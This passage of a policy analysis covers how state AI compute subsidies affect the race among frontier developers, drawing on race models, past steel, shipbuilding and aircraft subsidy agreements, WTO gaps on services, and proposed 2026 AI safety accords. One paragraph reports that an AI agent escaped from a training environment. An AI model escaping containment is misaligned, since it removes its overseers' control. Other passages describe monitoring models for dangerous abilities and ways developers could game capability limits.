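Gan's model contains no subsidies, but its equations can be used to estimate the effect of extra compute. If the three developers had 5% more compute and still used half of it for research, they would finish about eight days sooner. With 15% more, they would finish about three weeks sooner (15% is the upper limit estimated earlier for the state's share of spending outside China). Adding a fourth developer shortens the race by more than three months in Gan's main version. Subsidising a new competitor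 could therefore shorten the race much more than making compute slightly cheaper for the existing ones.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that developers move faster when they have more competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt it even if it dropped out, and dropping out would give up its chance of winning.

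In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can also make it safer when there are few firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another exception, a public project that puts safety first and encourages private firms to be more careful, and adds that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. Most governments that want to catch up with the leaders are not taking this approach.

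A subsidy for a new developer therefore speeds up the race if the developer gets close to the frontier and tries to win. A subsidy that keeps an existing competitor in business does too, as the Chinese cities' investment in Zhipu may have done. The models do not show how much public money it takes to create a serious competitor, or whether money can make up for a shortage of researchers.

Governments could require a subsidised developer to publish its discoveries. In Gan's model, if every developer published immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But if only the subsidised developer published, its rivals could use its discoveries while keeping their own secret.

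### Support for the leader

A larger lead can let a developer be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by how strongly the teams dislike losing to each other. If they consider losing as bad as a disaster, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. Jensen and colleagues' compute pricing model suggests that a small subsidy to one developer can instead increase the danger, because rivals still have a chance of winning.

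Even a long lead may not do much to reduce a developer's incentive to hurry. In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by 2.5% when three developers are level, because the developer is less likely to win the prize. The loss is still 2.1% for a developer a year ahead of two rivals, and 1.3% for one two years ahead. A government would have to buy a developer a very long lead to make the loss from waiting small.

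The leader might also refuse to use its lead for safety. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that if the United States combined its AI projects to beat China, slowing down could become politically harder even with a bigger lead. A modest subsidy to the leader will probably speed up development, because it buys more research without ending the competition. A very large subsidy could slow it, but the models leave out how foreign governments would respond. Those governments might subsidise their own developers until the lead was no larger than before.

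### Support for a distant follower

Most countries' AI developers are far behind the leading American companies, so subsidising them probably has little effect on the race. In Gan's model, a fourth developer expected to finish three years behind three evenly matched leaders would have about a 2% chance of winning the prize, and the leaders would have little reason to respond. If subsidies brought it within a year of them, its chance would rise to about 12%, giving the leaders more reason to respond.

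The models differ on whether a follower is dangerous while it remains behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends only on the most capable AI, so a follower that stays behind can hurry without adding to the danger. In Gan's model, any developer can cause a catastrophe, so a follower that neglects safety is a threat even if it has no chance of winning. Which assumption is right depends on whether AI somewhat behind the frontier can already do great harm, which none of the three models is designed to establish.

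None of them includes copying either. A follower can often learn cheaply from what leaders have published, so a subsidy may bring it closer to the leaders than you would expect from its budget. But many followers will never try to build frontier AI, and a subsidy that helps one of them adapt an existing model for local hospitals does not add a competitor.

### Support for compute that only serves customers

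Gan's model cannot directly show what happens when governments pay for compute that runs finished AI models, because developers' decisions in the model do not depend on revenue from customers. The main danger is that such compute frees developers' own chips for research. If public data centres did a tenth of the work that the three developers do for customers, and the developers moved the freed chips to capability research, the race would be about two weeks shorter by Gan's equations. If the public data centres served hospitals and ministries that the developers would not otherwise have served, the data centres would free no chips.

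Public purchases could slow the race while chips are scarce, because each chip that a government buys for its hospitals is unavailable to frontier developers. In a surplus this effect disappears, because developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. But more customers would bring developers more revenue that they could spend on research, and would make it easier for them to raise money. The models omit both effects, so they cannot show whether subsidised compute for customers would speed up the race on balance.

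### Racing for prestige

Governments may also race because they want their country to rank highly. They may keep spending for this reason after the commercial reasons have gone, because a country that stops may lose its place even if nobody is making money. South Korea, for example, aims to be one of the top three AI powers. Only three countries can meet that goal at a time, and any of them can later be overtaken.

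Competition for a decisive lead is different because the winner gains power over the losers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* represents this with a number, *W*, between 0 and 1. The winner of a race that ends safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. Suppose racing while its rival held back would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but leave only an 85% chance of avoiding a disaster that gave both countries nothing. If *W* is 1, racing is worth 0.62 to the country and holding back is worth 0.50. If *W* is 0.2, racing is worth 0.80 and holding back 0.90. In this example, racing is the better choice only if *W* is above about 0.55.

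Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. A race for prestige could be just as intense if leaders cared enough about coming first. But prestige depends on what people admire, so governments can change the goal of such a race.

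The Apollo programme shows how state funding can speed up a race. In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, mainly to beat the Soviet Union. The landing had no commercial purpose. NASA, the American space agency, received about 4.4% of federal spending in 1966. The hurry also made the programme less safe, and three astronauts died in a fire during a test in 1967. After the first landing met Kennedy's goal in 1969, NASA cancelled three planned landings, and by 1975 its share of federal spending had fallen to about 1%. The Soviet Union turned to space stations and launched the first one in 1971.

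The race to develop AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. A government could choose a goal that it can reach, such as a good model in its own language, and then stop. But a government that wants the world's most capable AI has another reason to spend each time a rival releases a new model. And if AI brings a decisive military or economic advantage, governments cannot replace that goal with a symbolic one just by agreeing to treat something else as prestigious.

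### Whether talk of a race causes one

Some critics think governments are creating the race by talking about it. Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University, calls the idea of an arms race between the United States and China a "self-fulfilling prophecy". She argues in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or help anyone else. No one knows where the race ends, so they have no obvious point to stop.

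In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think China is yet determined to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but they worry that the United States could provoke China into racing. Two of them argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that there was no race to AGI yet, contrary to what American officials and companies were saying.

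People who say the United States is in an AI race with China may be right, but they can also benefit from saying so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* describes how American politicians and companies use competition with China as an argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the United States should beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI has made a similar argument against restrictions on its use of copyrighted material.

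*The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes the claim that the race with China began as a fiction and that the real race is mostly between American companies. It also gives evidence against this claim, including a 1 trillion yuan investment plan by the Bank of China and Chinese advice to AI leaders not to travel to the United States. Neither proves that China is trying to reach AGI first. A government may finance AI to help its industries, and may discourage travel because it fears that foreign officials will question its experts.

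In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can either race or keep to a safe pace if the danger is in the middle range, so persuading each that the other will race could be enough to start a race. If the danger is low, they race whatever anyone says. The experiment also fits the critics' argument, since players often responded to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. But they were responding to what the rival had actually done, and the experiment did not test whether a false claim about the rival would have the same effect.

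Talk of China cannot explain the whole race. Gan's developers compete for a commercial prize without government encouragement, and American companies would still compete for customers and investors if politicians stopped mentioning China. The critics have a stronger case about subsidies, because governments set their spending partly by what they believe other governments are doing. A government that raises its spending after a rival's announcement, and does not reduce it when the rival fails to build what it promised, is responding to the talk.

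## Whether governments can agree to limit subsidies and capacity

If governments subsidise AI partly because other governments do, they could all gain by agreeing to stop. In the earlier example of two exporting countries, each nets $400 a year if neither subsidises and $288 if both do. A country that secretly breaks the agreement nets $448, which is $48 more than if it had complied. Once the other country finds out and subsidises too, the country that broke the agreement nets $112 a year less than it did under the agreement.

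Whether a government gains from cheating therefore depends on how quickly the other country finds out. If a government values each year's money 6% less than the previous year's, it does not gain as long as the other country finds out within 19 years. A government that thinks mainly of the next election might value each year's money 30% less, and then the other country has to find out within three years to prevent a gain.

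### Steel, ships, aircraft and airports

Past agreements differed most in what happened to a government or company that broke them.

| Agreement | What it limited | How members checked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European steel quotas, 1980–88 | Each company's output | Compulsory reports and inspections | Fine, usually 75 ECU per excess tonne |
| OECD shipbuilding agreement, 1994 | Most subsidies, and prices low enough to injure competitors | Reports and independent panels | Charge on the shipyard, then restricted access to ports (never in force) |
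| Airbus and Boeing, 1992 and 2021 | State loans for new aircraft | Exchange of information | None in the agreements themselves |
| EU airport aid rules, 2014 | Share of costs that public money can cover | Approval in advance and complaints from competitors | Repayment with interest |
| Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, since 2016 | Nothing binding | Members review each other's figures | None |

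The steel quotas were the strictest. In October 1980 the European Commission declared a "manifest crisis" and told each steelmaker how much it could produce. Fines for exceeding a quota were set in ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. If a mill earned 60 ECU above its running cost on an extra tonne, a fine of 75 ECU per tonne would turn that into a loss of 15 ECU. But if inspectors caught only half of the excess, the fine would average 37.50 ECU per tonne and overproducing would still be profitable. The German steelmaker Klöckner exceeded its quotas and repeatedly challenged the fines at the European Court of Justice.

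Quotas limited steel output without closing any plants. The closures came from a separate rule that let governments support a steelmaker only if it cut capacity, and required them to end most aid by the end of 1985. Steelmakers closed roughly 30 million tonnes of capacity in the first half of the 1980s.

The shipbuilding agreement would have banned most subsidies in the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Norway and the United States. All of them ratified it except the United States, where large yards that mainly built warships wanted to keep federal loan guarantees. The agreement therefore never took effect. China had not signed it, and began its own shipbuilding programme 12 years later.

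In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed that governments could lend an aircraft maker no more than a third of the cost of developing a new model. The United States withdrew in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about aid to Airbus, and the Europeans complained about aid to Boeing. The WTO took until 2019 to authorise American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and until 2020 to authorise European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. Neither company had to repay its past subsidies. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years, promised to lend on market terms and agreed to work together against unfair support for aircraft makers elsewhere, chiefly in China.

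The EU's airport rules let governments pay up to 75% of an investment at an airport with fewer than a million passengers a year, and less at larger ones. The investment must have good prospects of use and must not simply duplicate a nearby airport. In 2014 the Commission ordered Poland to recover about €22 million that local authorities had spent converting a military airfield at Gdynia, about 25 kilometres from Gdansk's airport. The company that ran it went bankrupt before regular flights began.

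The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity grew out of a G20 summit in 2016. Its 33 members, including China, exchanged figures on capacity and subsidies and agreed on principles for reducing them. When the forum's first mandate ended in 2019, China declined to extend it and left.

### Why the EU's rules achieved more

The European Commission can act against a government without its consent. Competitors can complain, courts enforce the decisions, and a country cannot escape them without leaving the EU. China, by contrast, gave up very little by leaving the steel forum. In the 1980s, the Commission could also bargain by approving aid in return for closures.

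The steel closures China paid for from 2016 were larger than Europe's, but China announced them in February 2016, before the forum existed. The forum's main achievement was better information, which is why the size of the surplus is now known.

Binding rules also had serious weaknesses. The steel quotas depended on past output, so they protected weak mills along with strong ones. The Commission had to negotiate import limits too, or foreign steel would have replaced what European mills no longer made. For airports, EU courts did not settle until 2012 that a government grant for a runway could count as state aid. By then, EU grants had helped pay for some of the emptiest airports in Europe.

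EU state aid law covers services as well as goods, so it already applies when a member state helps to pay for a data centre. The matching money that national treasuries provide for the gigafactories can be state aid, but money that the Commission spends directly is not.

American states have no such authority above them, although their tax exemptions may be the largest subsidy for compute outside China. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri voluntarily agreed to stop paying companies to move across the state line in Kansas City, but by 2024 Kansas was offering to help pay for new stadiums to attract two of Missouri's best-known sports teams.

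### The gap in trade law

The WTO's subsidy agreement covers goods. It bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. Governments can act against other subsidies aimed at particular companies or industries if these harm foreign producers. An importing country can impose a duty equal to the subsidy or complain to the WTO.

Rented compute is a service. In the 1990s WTO members promised to negotiate rules on subsidies for services, but they have never agreed on any. A country that suffers from such a subsidy can ask for talks, and the other government has to give the request "sympathetic consideration".

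Suppose a state-owned company rents GPUs to foreign customers for 40 cents an hour when they cost it 79 cents an hour to provide, and the state covers the difference. A competitor abroad loses its customers, but its government cannot impose a duty because no goods cross the border. The shipbuilding negotiators had the same problem, because a Greek owner can buy a ship in South Korea and register it in Panama without importing it anywhere. The negotiators therefore planned to have ports refuse to load or unload ships from a yard that refused to pay the charge imposed on it.

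A government could still challenge some of the measures surrounding the sale, most easily support that depends on using domestic chips, because chips are goods. China's electricity discount for data centres with Chinese chips looks open to challenge, and in 2016 the WTO ruled against India for requiring some solar developers to use Indian-made cells. But the obvious complainant is the United States, which would be objecting to discrimination against chips that it restricts its own companies from selling to China.

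Products made with subsidised compute are goods too. If compute accounts for 1.5% of a car's price and the state pays half of that, the subsidy is 0.75% of the price. WTO rules require an importing country to drop a case if the subsidy is below 1%, so a case could proceed against very few products.

A foreign company with a data centre inside the subsidising country might have a better claim. Some governments have promised to treat foreign providers of computer services like their own, which can include giving them the same subsidies, but many excluded subsidies from that promise.

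The EU has gone further on its own. Since July 2023 its Foreign Subsidies Regulation has let the Commission investigate companies that do business in the EU with foreign state support, including those that sell services. The Commission can make them repay the subsidy or reduce their capacity. In 2024 it let e&, a telecoms company controlled by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), buy part of a European competitor only after e& agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee. The Commission could probably treat a Gulf company that rents cheap GPUs to European customers the same way, but it could not help a European provider that loses customers in Kenya to such a company.

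Even a strong WTO case may go unresolved, because a government that loses can appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Governments can agree on better rules among themselves, as the EU and Britain did in 2020 with a trade agreement that covers subsidies for services.

### What the AI agreements cover

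The AI agreements and proposals of late 2026 are mostly about safety practice.

| | Subsidies | Capacity | Speed | Safety practice | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No | No | Yes | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | No | No | No | Yes | Independent experts |
| OpenAI's capability limits (proposed) | No | No | Indirectly | Yes | Nobody named |
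| Amodei's principles for legislation (proposed) | No | Only abroad, through chip controls | Yes | Yes | Evaluators inside each company |

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have a second team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and give the results to a board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

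Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump did suggest a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. The accord's text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the four steps into law.

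The accord could reduce risk even though it leaves developers free to choose their speed. In Gan's model of three racing developers, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25% at every developer cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The risk does not fall further because the developers then race faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves good purposes. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, which also created the steel forum, has no court or inspectors.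 The UAE is not a member, though it may soon have more compute than most members.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and it argues for shared rules on the grounds that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

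OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure does not cover. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at writing software or doing research.

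*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five elements of the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei also supports three American bills that would slow or restrain China. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that, under the plan, American companies would slow down only as long as China stays behind.

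Companies that agree on limits among themselves may break competition law, as China's polysilicon producers found when they tried to cut capacity together. Gan notes that American authorities weigh the benefits of joint research and standard-setting against the harm, and would treat limits on the speed of research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is harder to draw for data centres, because an agreement to build fewer of them could slow dangerous research but would also raise rents.

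Governments have agreements about compute, but these aim to secure supply. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led statement on AI supply chains, predicts that AI will drive demand for energy and critical minerals. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* calls for AI to rest on economic security and "fair competition", which is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing subsidies.

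### Chip export controls

American export controls already limit how much compute China can have by restricting the advanced chips it can buy. The United States enforces them with inspectors and penalties. In July 2025, for example, Cadence, a maker of chip design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million for selling its products to a Chinese military university. But China never agreed to this limit, and the United States accepts no equivalent limit on itself.

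The controls reduce China's supply of advanced chips, but they can also add to a surplus elsewhere, as they did when foreign customers had to give up 300 megawatts. China has responded by building its own industry. Aaronson describes a 2022 directive requiring Chinese state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. She also links the computing vouchers offered by 17 Chinese cities to the higher data-centre costs that the controls caused. Some Chinese subsidies are therefore partly a response to American policy, and China is unlikely to give them up while the controls remain.

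The controls have also damaged trust. China challenged them at the WTO in December 2022. Aaronson quotes a Chinese computer scientist who fears that a country without its own AI could be "sanctioned and suppressed". She adds that frequent US rule changes also confuse and annoy the country's trading partners. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. That eased the shortage but made the controls look more like a source of income than a safety measure.

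Still, export controls give the United States something to offer. It could relax them in return for verified limits on Chinese training, much as the Commission approved steel aid in return for closures. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, would have required exported chips to reveal their location in its original 2025 form. Inspectors would need the same technology to check a limit that applied to both countries.

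### What a surplus does to cooperation

Losses can make governments readier to agree. Europe accepted steel quotas only after demand had collapsed, and the Airbus truce came when the pandemic had cut sales at both companies. But steel has been in surplus for years without a worldwide deal. This may be because China's exports push much of the cost of its surplus onto other countries, which gives it less reason to bargain. If the losses from unused computing capacity fall on a country's own taxpayers, as with an empty airport, no treaty is needed because those taxpayers can demand a change. A treaty is most useful against subsidised exports, but in that case the exporting country may also gain most from refusing.

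A large data centre is hard to hide. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip estimated for Colossus, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 1.5 megawatts and could be inside an ordinary office building. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' queries. Large sites are therefore easier to count than subsidies, which can be tax exemptions or cheap loans, and much easier than training runs.

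A surplus makes that last problem worse. Training a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days takes 21.6 million chip-hours. That costs $108 million at $5 an hour, SpaceX's asking price for H200s in November 2026, but about $11 million at 50 cents. Many more companies, and some criminal groups, could pay the lower price. A chip owner close to bankruptcy may also vet its customers less carefully. A rule that now has to bind perhaps five developers might then have to bind dozens. Cheap chips would not give every developer the fast connections and skilled researchers needed for frontier work, but a much weaker model may already be dangerous if misused.

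Trade disputes could also disrupt talks on safety. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. But even with chip controls in force, the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and in November they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A dispute over subsidies would make a safety agreement harder to reach, but probably not impossible if both governments feared the same disaster.

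### Whether to negotiate the two together

A subsidy agreement would do little by itself to slow frontier AI. Outside China, the state pays for at most about 15% of new compute, and private companies would probably replace some of what governments stopped funding. An agreement could matter more if it kept governments from creating new frontier developers. It could also get governments used to reporting where their data centres are and who uses them, which an agreement on dangerous AI would also require.

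Combining negotiations on subsidies and on the most dangerous training would be risky, because they need different participants. A subsidy agreement has to include the EU, Japan, the Gulf states and American state governments. A training agreement could start with the United States, China and a few companies. If neither could take effect without the other, a dispute over a tax exemption in Ohio or cheap power in Abu Dhabi could hold up a limit on training. Countries that are behind might also see a subsidy ban as a way to keep them behind, and demand concessions on safety in return.

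Cheating is also more tempting in a safety agreement. A government that secretly subsidises its data centres can expect others to retaliate for years. If it secretly trains a model that gives it a decisive military advantage, the others may never be able to retaliate. The three or 19 years in the opening example would be far too long, and inspectors might have to discover a violation within weeks. A record of honest reporting on subsidies would therefore be encouraging, but it would not show that governments could trust each other to comply with limits on training.

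### A register of supported sites

A useful first step would be a public register of state-supported data centres above, say, 20 megawatts, or about 13,000 chips like those in Colossus. Governments would publish the site-by-site records that researchers lack for China, including tax relief and hours sold at full price, along with the shares of each site's compute that go to foreign customers and to training. Britain could propose the register during its G20 presidency, with the EU and Japan as early members. The EU has not yet chosen its gigafactories and Noetra has not started building, so both could write the reporting rules into their contracts.

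The steel forum relied on its members' own figures, but auditors could check some of the figures in a compute register against electricity bills. A site with 100,000 chips like those in Colossus would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year if its chips ran at full load all year. If the site reported 90% use but bought only 0.5 terawatt-hours, its figures would be wrong. Chips use electricity even when no customer is paying for their work, so auditors would also need to see the sales records.

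Inspectors can learn little about training from electricity bills, so they would need access to the data centre or the developer. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Governments could ask the same evaluators to visit a few sites on the register and test whether they can tell training from other work without reading customers' data.

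Friendly governments that will not disclose the tax relief they give individual sites are unlikely to accept a limit on it. If they do disclose it and the figures match the electricity bills, they could next try a modest rule like Beijing's instruction to cities not to add large data centres while existing ones are less than half used.
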